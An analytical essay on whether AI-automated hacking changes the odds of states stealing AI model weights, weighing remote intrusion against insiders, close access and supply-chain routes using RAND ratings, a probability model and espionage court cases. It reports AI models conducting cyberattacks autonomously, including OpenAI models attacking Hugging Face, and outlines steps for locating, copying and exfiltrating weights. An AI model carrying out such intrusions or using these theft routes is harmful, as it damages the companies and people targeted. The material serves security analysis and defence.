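# Does AI-automated hacking matter if states steal model weights through insiders and physical access?

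## What it takes to steal model weights, and the routes open to a state

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic spends heavily on chips, data and research to produce them, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company. This makes them an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, which can break into the company's computers over a network, recruit or threaten an employee, get a person or a device close to the machines, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the company.

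AI systems can now carry out much of a hacking operation on their own, so some people fear that model weights will become easier to steal. Sceptics reply that a determined state would rely on insiders and physical access anyway, so better hacking changes little. Whether they are right depends on what stealing weights requires and how much of it a state can do remotely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but weights have leaked. The US research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of the subject's common vocabulary, counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

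### Why a copy is enough

Training a leading model is slow and expensive. RAND estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 would take a single graphics processor thousands of years, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, but a thief still avoids the time and expense of training. To run the model, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Many employees know the architecture, it takes up little space, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

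The developer also cannot see what anyone asks a stolen copy to do, or cut off a user. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many safeguards are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and share the altered model.

Model weights take up far more storage than most secrets. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which is too much for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation. An insider who wants to give the weights away must get a machine to copy them and then get the copy out of the building or off the network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the research ideas behind a model, such as training methods, as a separate target for spies. Some of the most valuable of those ideas are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call.

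The size of model weights also rules out some of the more exotic spying methods. A side-channel attack extracts a computer's secrets from stray signals such as radio emissions, sound or power use. According to RAND, many experts think such signals carry too little data to leak a whole model, although they could leak the key that decrypts one. Size prevents people from memorizing the weights or leaking them through slow channels, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone carrying a storage drive, since a few terabytes fit on one small enough for a pocket.

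### The four steps of a theft

RAND describes attackers as having to reach the weights, gain access to them and exfiltrate them, which means moving them out of the victim's control. Here it helps to split exfiltration into copying the weights and getting the copy out, which makes four steps in total.

1. **Finding the weights.** They exist in more than one place. RAND lists training systems, research systems, the company's internal services, the public service, and the premises of any other organisation that runs the model. There may also be backups, snapshots left over from training, or a copy that a researcher meant to delete. A hacker has to search for these, while an engineer may simply know.
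2. **Gaining access.** The thief needs a working password or key, a flaw in the software, a person with permission, or hands on the machine. Standing next to the server does not always suffice, because a stolen disk is useless if its contents are encrypted. RAND's answer is that an intruder can leave behind a device or program that captures the key when a legitimate user next logs in.
3. **Copying.** Using a model and reading its weights are different permissions. Most work requires only questions and answers, so a company can give staff an interface that never releases the underlying numbers. An employee who works with the model every day may therefore be unable to copy it.
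4. **Getting the copy out.** It leaves over a network or on a storage device. A transfer of terabytes is conspicuous if anyone is watching, and a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to stretch covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years.

A theft fails if any one of these steps fails, but different steps can use different methods. An employee might reveal where the weights are and leave the rest to hackers, or hackers might obtain the key to an encrypted disk that someone else carries out. A combined operation is a theft in which remote intrusion and human or physical help each supply a necessary step, so the theft would fail if either were removed.

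### Sorting the routes

Remote intrusion means breaking into computers over a network, with no helper inside and nobody physically near the target. An insider is anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, who helps a thief, knowingly or not. Close access is spying that requires a person or device to be physically near the target, such as hiding a recorder or entering a data centre. A thief may also get in through the supply chain, the firms that provide the developer's equipment, software and services.

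RAND's list is more detailed, with 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is one technique that brings a thief closer to the weights. To draw up the list, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It included a technique if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched that the technique had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. The table matches each category to its main route, a simplification that RAND does not make.

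| RAND's category | Attack vectors | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Remote intrusion |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Remote intrusion, often with an unknowing insider |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Remote intrusion |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Remote intrusion |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Remote intrusion |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Mostly close access |
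| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Close access |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Supply chain, remote or physical |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Insiders |

Twenty of the 38 vectors fall in the five categories that mainly involve remote intrusion. That count is weak evidence of which route a state would choose, because it depends on how finely RAND divides each kind of attack. RAND splits the exploitation of software flaws into four vectors, according to whether a fix exists and how many flaws the attacker has available, but uses a single vector for both bribing employees and persuading willing ones.

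Two of the AI-specific vectors, model extraction and model distillation, also fall outside theft as the term applies here. In both, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights or train an imitation, without taking the weights file itself.

### Hardware in transit and software from afar

The term "supply chain attack" covers very different operations. One is interdiction, which means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer and altering it. Someone has to know about the shipment, get hold of it, open it, and send it on without arousing suspicion. Tampering at the factory is similar because it also needs people in the right place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that compromising hardware in general takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting local presence.

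An attacker can compromise a company's software from abroad, without tampering with its hardware. In late 2022 somebody planted a malicious package among the components of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models, and it extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The SolarWinds hackers reached Microsoft, Intel and several US government departments through one supplier's software. Software supply-chain compromise therefore belongs with remote intrusion unless an insider at the supplier helps. A count of "supply chain" cases meant to show that physical spying matters more than hacking should exclude these remote attacks.

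### Cases on the border

Suppose an employee receives a convincing message and types a password into a false login page. Under the definition above, the employee is an insider, having authorised access and having helped the thief unknowingly, and a theft that proceeds from there over the network is a combined operation. RAND instead classes this trick as compromised credentials, alongside password cracking, and reserves human intelligence for people who are bribed, threatened, persuaded or planted. The choice matters to the argument because the thief meets nobody and hardly risks arrest, and software can send such messages by the thousand. A sceptic who counts tricked employees as insiders can cite many more past breaches, but also concedes that AI can automate part of the insider route.

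A bribed cleaner who plugs a device into a computer is both an insider and a means of close access, because the cleaner is allowed in the room but not allowed to touch the computer. RAND cites thieves who posed as overnight janitors at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, which are devices or programs that record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. If hackers abroad used passwords gathered this way to reach a model's weights, the operation would combine close access with remote hacking.

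The supplier's technician is harder still, because the answer depends on whether the thief uses the technician himself or his firm's network connection. A technician who carries an infected USB stick into a data centre is an insider, whether or not he knows what is on it. RAND repeats a Yahoo News report that the planners of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant. The hackers who stole customer data from the American retailer Target also came through a maintenance firm, but they broke into the heating and ventilation company's systems and used its network connection, so no technician had to visit.

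A short public account of an incident may not show whether an insider was involved. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, says that an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. This was an insider case if someone at the contractor shared the access, but remote intrusion through a supplier if outsiders stole it over the network. Either way, reaching the model means being able to use it, which is well short of having its weights.

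### Grades of attacker and of security

RAND also grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation, from operational capacity 1 (OC1) to OC5. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is meant to withstand the attacker grade with the same number. The figures below are upper bounds.

| Attacker grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
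| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider acting alone | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

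The grades measure effort, regardless of route. RAND's descriptions of OC4 and OC5 both include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations alongside hackers, so a state at either grade can choose any of the routes or combine them.

RAND puts insiders in OC3, but it means someone like a disgruntled researcher, who has good access and few resources. Each higher grade includes the capacities of the ones below it, so an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, backed by its money, training and equipment, is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. A company at SL3 has therefore not necessarily dealt with insiders who work for a state.

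The leading companies do not seem to be ready for that. Security reviews place Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* story of 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and identifies the scale as RAND's. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level five (SL5), which it defined cautiously as a system for which one could "plausibly" claim that it stops most top-priority operations.

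### What "AI cyber advances" means

In this debate, AI-automated hacking means AI models finding software flaws and carrying out intrusions with little human help. The flaws include zero-days, which the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. For example, in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

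*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026, AI agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. This change is recent: when people attempted hacking tasks in an earlier RAND experiment, AI help made no statistically significant difference.

Advances in AI-automated hacking first affect remote intrusion and the remote steps of operations that also use insiders or physical access. They do not put a person in a server room or open a crate in transit. AI that helps an intelligence service identify likely recruits or write to them is a separate development that affects the insider route.

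## The argument that AI-automated hacking changes little

In its strongest form, the sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. A top state can get the weights through people, close access or tampered equipment, even if the company's network defences hold.
2. AI adds little to the remote intrusion that such a state can already carry out.
3. AI does not make the human and physical routes much easier.
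4. The routes are separate, so better hacking does not help with the others.

The conclusion is that AI-automated hacking barely changes the odds of a top state stealing the weights. This depends on the last two premises, which are easy to overlook. They could be false, because AI might help a spy agency find employees who would betray their company, and a hacker might finish a theft that an employee could only begin.

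No published author appears to accept all four premises. Most writers on the subject defend one of them, usually while arguing for something else, such as stricter staff vetting.

### How the odds combine

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. Let r be the chance that the state steals the weights by remote intrusion, and h the chance that it steals them by any other route. The weights stay safe only if both fail. If the routes are separate, the chance of that is (1 − r)(1 − h), so the chance of theft is:

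P = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − h)

Now suppose that AI raises r from 0.2 to 0.6. The effect on P depends on h. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance by other routes (h) | P when r = 0.2 | P when r = 0.6 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Better hacking raises the overall chance of theft, P, only when the other routes would have failed. The increase in P therefore equals the increase in the hackers' chance of success, r, multiplied by (1 − h), where h is the chance that another route succeeds. If r triples from 0.2 to 0.6, P rises by 8 percentage points when h is 0.8 and by 32 when h is 0.2.

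For the same rise in r to add less than five points, h must be above 0.875. The sceptic therefore has to show that insiders and tampered equipment would deliver the weights about nine times in ten, which is a much stronger claim than that they are a serious danger.

The sceptic's conclusion also holds if AI barely raises r, because P then barely changes. To refute the argument on these terms, a critic has to show both that a top state's spies would often fail and that AI would make the state's hackers much better.

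The rise in r from 0.2 to 0.6 is never negligible for the company, because it halves the chance of keeping the weights whatever h is. That chance falls from 0.64 to 0.32 when h is 0.2, and from 0.16 to 0.08 when h is 0.8. A sceptic can fairly answer that a company with a 16% chance of keeping its weights was probably going to lose them anyway.

In this formula, h has to reflect what the state would do as well as what it could do. A service that could recruit an engineer may decide against it, because an arrest would expose its agents, while hackers working from their own country risk much less. So h is not necessarily high just because a top state "can" get the weights through people.

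Multiplying the two chances also assumes that they are independent. A company that is careless about passwords may also be careless about visitors. The routes would then tend to succeed or fail together, and P would be lower than the formula gives. Combined operations, where neither route would work alone, need a different formula.

### Cheaper, faster and open to more states

A sceptic can accept that AI changes hacking a great deal and still hold that a top state's odds of stealing model weights stay the same. The argument does not settle whether AI makes theft cheaper or quicker, or makes it possible for states that could not have tried before.

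There is good evidence that hacking is getting cheaper. In an earlier RAND experiment, people did not do significantly better on a set of hacking challenges when they had AI help. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, so they are very different from an attack on a defended AI company. But people in the earlier experiment had almost never solved the harder ones, even with AI tools.

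*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) forecasts that AI agents will intensify competition between states by reducing the labour that attacks require, and will then spread to criminal groups and less capable states as costs fall.

The spread to weaker states matters because the sceptical argument is about top states. A country with no recruiters in San Francisco and no hold over equipment suppliers has a low h, so the formula gives AI a large effect. Suppose ten such countries each have an independent 5% chance of stealing a company's weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If AI raises each country's chance to 15%, that figure rises to about 80%. AI could therefore put the weights in much more danger even if the strong conclusion holds for China.

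Lower costs can also improve a single attacker's odds. If each intrusion attempt has a 5% chance of success and a state can afford four attempts, r is about 0.19. If automation lets it afford 18, r is about 0.60. This calculation favours the attacker, since a failed attempt can alert the defender and later attempts may fail for the same reason. The sceptic's best answer is that a top state already had enough hackers and money.

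### Would spies succeed anyway?

The premise with the most published support is that a top state can get the weights without hacking. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, gave an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident, given what the weights are worth to someone offering bribes or making threats.

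But the 2% rate of betrayal is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on how many people have access. With five people instead of 50, the same calculation gives about a 10% chance of a leak. Nevo recommended cutting the number of people with access and arranging systems so that no single person or small group can take the weights. A company that did this could reduce h to well below the level the sceptic needs.

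Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that planting spies and seducing, cajoling or threatening employees works at large scale, though the public hears more about hacking. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought China could get into American AI companies by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. Aschenbrenner also cited a security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights of a future human-level AI if it made this its top priority, even after a private company's crash programme to protect them. That estimate covers every route, including hacking, so it does not show that spies would succeed without hacking.

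Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Their sources described pressure on researchers through relatives and property in China, weak physical security, and data centres that depend on Chinese-made parts. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people, and penetrating a company is easier than stealing terabytes of weights. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, draws on their findings and calls for government vetting of staff who work on the riskiest models. OpenAI found a recording device in its offices, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, so someone may already be trying physical access too.

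None of these writers concludes that hacking is unimportant. They mention spies to show that AI companies need far better security of every kind.

### How RAND's experts rated the routes

The closest thing to public estimates of r and h is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that is the source of the grades of attacker and security. The researchers asked experts how likely an attacker of each grade would be to carry out each of the 38 attack vectors against a single target. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the range of scores within each category.

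| Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
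| Unauthorised physical access | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

At OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, all five human intelligence vectors score 5, including bribing staff, extorting them and planting a candidate in a job. Those scores fit the sceptic's argument, but all four ways of running unauthorised code also score 5, so the experts did not think that such a state needs spies to make up for weak hackers.

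At OC4, however, which is a standard operation by a leading state service, exploiting software flaws scores 4 or 5, while planting a candidate scores only 3. Leading services can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. The scores therefore support the sceptic's argument best if stealing the weights is one of a state's very highest priorities.

Scores for physical access are more mixed, even at OC5. Getting past a building's controls scores 5, direct access to sensitive systems scores 4, and defeating the hardware's physical security scores 3. Compromising the services and equipment a company uses scores 5, but this vector includes software, so the score is weak evidence about interdiction.

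For these scores, Nevo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker then needed other techniques to get them. The scores therefore shouldn't be read as values of r and h. A score of 5 for bribery means that a top state would very probably get useful help from an insider, but that help might be only a password or a floor plan.

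The experts also had to imagine a victim at SL1, an average technology company with only the most common protections. The leading AI companies are reportedly close to SL3, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against them on many routes. For attacks that target a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts instead assumed that the defence was in place. This difference in assumptions makes the routes harder to compare.

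The sceptic's argument depends on the points where the experts disagreed most. They gave very different answers about human intelligence, physical access and supply chains, but their views on ordinary hacking varied relatively little. They also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and Nevo and colleagues published a rough centre of opinion rather than a strict average. The scores for human intelligence at OC5 are therefore much less certain than a uniform row of fives suggests.

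Even so, the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that companies should put serious effort into stopping them. This supports a moderately high h, but it is a much weaker claim than saying a state would get the weights through insiders nine times in ten.

### Ideas are easier to leak than weights

A newer RAND finding seems to strengthen the sceptic's case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported in July 2026 that experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every attacker grade, from amateurs (OC1) to top states (OC5). In the 2024 ratings, the same category scored 1 throughout for OC1 and OC2.

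Most of the difference comes from what is being stolen. The 2026 ratings concern the research ideas behind a model, many of which an employee can remember. A researcher might explain one at a party or a conference without being bribed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added two human routes that hardly matter for weights: drawing an idea out of someone in conversation, and approaching former employees. Former employees no longer have access to the weights, but they still remember the ideas.

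Companies can keep weights on a few servers, and RAND's SL2 benchmark forbids storing them on laptops, but ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An amateur's chance of hearing something valuable from a talkative researcher is therefore almost no evidence of a state's chance of persuading a researcher to copy several terabytes of weights.

The study was also fairly small. Twenty experts took part, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and three specialised in human intelligence attacks. Their backgrounds seem to have influenced their views on physical spying. Some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals were necessary or worth the cost, while experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly called them essential. The intelligence veterans may know of cases that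 never became public, or they may overrate the methods they know best.

The finding does suggest a broader sceptical argument that a state able to pick up ideas in conversation has less need for the weights. But ideas and weights are poor substitutes for each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

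### Does AI make a top state's hackers better?

The first of two reasons to think that AI adds little to a top state's hacking is that its hackers are already so good that there is little left to improve. This fits the high OC5 scores for exploiting software flaws. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. He guessed that China holds dozens or hundreds of zero-days as a result. A capable state can also get a continuous supply of flaws by breaking into the channels through which other people report them to software makers.

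If r is already close to 1, hacking is already an excellent way to steal weights, so it is odd for the sceptic to say that people and physical access decide the outcome. The high scores are also for a victim at SL1. Much better defences would lower r, and AI could then raise it again.

The other reason is that AI is bad at what elite hackers do. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) makes the clearest case for this, arguing that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI models are much better at detection. They find flaws quickly, but become less useful and more likely to fail as the work moves to exploiting a flaw, manipulating the victim's systems and producing the intended effect. AI therefore makes attackers more efficient but not much more effective, and the most advanced state hackers might do worse with it.

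Maschmeyer's best evidence is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Hackers sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model for 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, but got into only a few. They relied mostly on well-known tools that a well-equipped defender can recognise. Maschmeyer infers that the same approach would probably have failed against a single valuable target chosen in advance, which is what a state faces when it wants a particular company's weights.

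That inference is already dated. His cases end in February 2026, and he published in April, three months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own. A low success rate with a 2025 model is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Maschmeyer also says his predictions hold only if defenders adopt AI as attackers do and fix the flaws it finds, and if AI development stays on its present course. He admits that organisations often patch slowly, and that attackers may win if this continues.

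Others expect the main benefit to go to less capable attackers. John Hultquist, a threat analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that he expects AI to help small criminal groups more than state hackers on average. Spies may not want extra speed and scale if these make an operation easier for defenders to notice, although he thinks this could change. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* puts the biggest gains among moderately resourced groups, which include some state hackers. Both views are compatible with AI changing little for the most capable states and a lot for the states just below them.

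Some also dispute the premise. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI is increasing the sophistication of attacks as well as their speed and scale. CNAS (2025) argues that attackers might gain more than defenders because the most powerful AI takes a lot of computing power to run. A defender may be unable to afford it across a whole network, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. This reasoning applies especially to a rich state attacking a single company.

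### Recruitment, and whether the routes are separate

None of these authors argues that AI leaves recruitment and physical spying as hard as before. The claim is plausible for the physical steps, and it has some appeal for recruitment because that can be slow and personal. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that recruiters may start with small favours that seem harmless and later use them as blackmail. But a sceptic would still have to show that AI helps little in choosing whom to approach.

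No one really defends treating the routes as separate either. The best support for it is Nevo and colleagues' judgement that a single open attack vector is usually enough to compromise an organisation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a state's hackers, recruiters and hardware specialists working on the same target at once. The formula can still apply if each team makes its own attempt and the state needs only one to succeed.

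Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real campaign to chain techniques from different categories, so that one makes the next possible. The formula cannot account for this. For example, a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that a flaw in the company's systems would have let any employee take model weights off its servers undetected, and that it went unfixed for months. An ordinary employee who wanted to steal the weights could have done so with help from someone who knew about the flaw. If AI helps a state find flaws like this one, it raises h as well as r.

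## Recruited, coerced and planted staff

The expert scores from Nevo and colleagues only loosely support the sceptics' first premise, that a top state could get the weights without hacking. Court cases show more concretely what employees have taken and how their employers found out. No state is publicly known to have recruited someone to copy a leading AI model's weights, so the evidence comes from thefts of documents, user records and hacking tools.

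### Five ways to use people

Three of the five human routes that RAND lists rely on individual staff. The other two, organisational leverage and approved access, rely on a company's owners or managers.

| Route | What the thief does | One of RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays someone, asks a favour, or encourages someone who already has a grievance or a cause | Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America |
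| Extortion | Threatens an employee or the employee's friends and family | Russia's alleged threats to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers |
| Candidate placement | Trains someone who then applies for a sensitive job | Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who rose to a senior post in British intelligence |
| Organisational leverage | Invests in a company or works with it, then uses that position to get access | Huawei, which US prosecutors accused of using ordinary business with American firms to steal trade secrets |
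| Approved access | Gets some or all of the company's leaders to agree, often secretly | Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used to monitor internet traffic with court authorisation |

Some of these examples are weak evidence about a foreign state stealing from an AI company. The FBI used Carnivore inside its own country with court permission, and a foreign service has no such power over an American company's leaders. The case of Hanjuan Jin, which RAND also cites for candidate placement, doesn't show that anyone planted her. Prosecutors accused Jin, an engineer at Motorola, of taking confidential material for China after she had worked there for years. In 2012 a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage.

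More usefully, RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who he is and what he wants. This matters because most employees would refuse a foreign agent who openly asked them to betray the company, and many would report him. The recruiter can pretend to work for anyone and pick a story that suits the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI companies should be more open might agree to help a supposed transparency campaign. An employee can also take money without seeing it as a bribe, for instance as a fee for trying out a new product.

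### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence services usually describe recruitment as a cycle of five stages. An officer spots someone who has useful access or could get it, then assesses what that person wants, fears and can reach. The officer develops the person by building a relationship, often under a pretext such as consulting work, then recruits them by asking for help. Finally, the officer handles them by giving instructions, paying them and keeping the contact hidden.

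Saudi Arabia's operation against Twitter went through these stages quickly. According to US prosecutors, a Saudi official cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, and gave him a luxury watch in London in December 2014. About a week later, Abouammo looked up the private contact details of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family. He later received at least $300,000. He left Twitter in 2015. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, so prosecutors proved the state's role in his case.

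His colleague Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, had much wider access. His job did not require him to look at users' private details, but Twitter's systems let him. Prosecutors say an intermediary approached him in February 2015 and that he met the Saudi official in Washington in May. Within a week he started looking up accounts, and he looked up more than 6,000 in six months.

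The *New York Times* reported that Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah. Twitter confronted and suspended him in December 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

Alzabarah, an engineer, was systematically searching the company's records about three months after the first approach, so recruitment is not always slow. But he only had to look up and pass on email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. A recruit who could see a model's weights in a storage system would still have to copy terabytes of data and move it out.

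### Recruiting American sailors

RAND mentions two US Navy sailors whom the FBI arrested in 2023 for selling military information to China. One of them, Jinchao Wei, served on the assault ship USS *Essex* and had a security clearance. A Chinese intelligence officer contacted him on social media in February 2022, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Over about 18 months, Wei sold him photographs, details of ships' movements and dozens of technical manuals for roughly $12,000. A jury convicted Wei of espionage in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him in January 2026 to nearly 17 years in prison. The other sailor, Wenheng Zhao, pleaded guilty and received 27 months.

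In July 2025, the US Justice Department also charged Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, neither of whom was in the armed forces, with acting as agents of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors alleged that they helped leave $10,000 in cash in a locker in January 2022 as payment for national security information, then looked for sailors the ministry might recruit. Chen allegedly sent a Chinese intelligence officer photographs he had taken of a notice board at a Navy recruiting station, which listed new recruits and their home towns, with "China" beside most of the names.

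That is spotting, the earliest stage of the cycle, and it apparently took a lot of work to produce a list of people who didn't yet have access to anything. The Wei case shows that an intelligence service can recruit someone with a friendly message and a small sum. But sailors earn much less than AI researchers, so the sum is a poor guide to what it would cost to bribe someone at OpenAI or Anthropic.

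### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, committed the best-documented insider theft from a leading AI company. He helped develop software for the data centres that train and run Google's models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the charges in 2024, he had access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported. He took information about chips, networking and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

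No intelligence officer appears to have recruited Ding. According to The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from the trial, in August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a commercial recruiter in China. The recruiter connected him with six companies, with little result, and in April 2022 introduced him to the chairman of a Beijing start-up. Ding spoke to the chairman in May and made his first large upload to a personal account on 21 May. In June the start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He later left the start-up to found his own company, while still working for Google.

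Prosecutors said that Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Google's security staff only became suspicious in December 2023, when they noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator questioned him by video and had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, then closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, but his intern had been scanning his badge at the office, and nobody at Google noticed that his laptop was abroad.

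About three weeks later, an outsider told Google that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then checked his activity properly and went to the FBI within days. At the trial, Google staff said their software tracked six million uploads and downloads a day, and that Ding's way of copying text had removed the labels the software relied on. So a large company with good logs missed the theft for about 19 months, and might have missed it for longer if he had not given the presentation in Beijing.

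Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The engineer still managed to keep 14,000 pages, so a trained agent with state backing could presumably do better.

But documents are much easier to take than weights. Even at one megabyte per page, the documents Ding took would total 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of the two terabytes that a model with a trillion weights fills. He also copied material that engineers in his position were supposed to read. His case is good evidence that a determined employee can leak a company's technical knowledge, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as a separate problem from stealing weights, but weaker evidence that he could have taken a model.

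### Was China behind it?

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand but threw out all seven for espionage. He found that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

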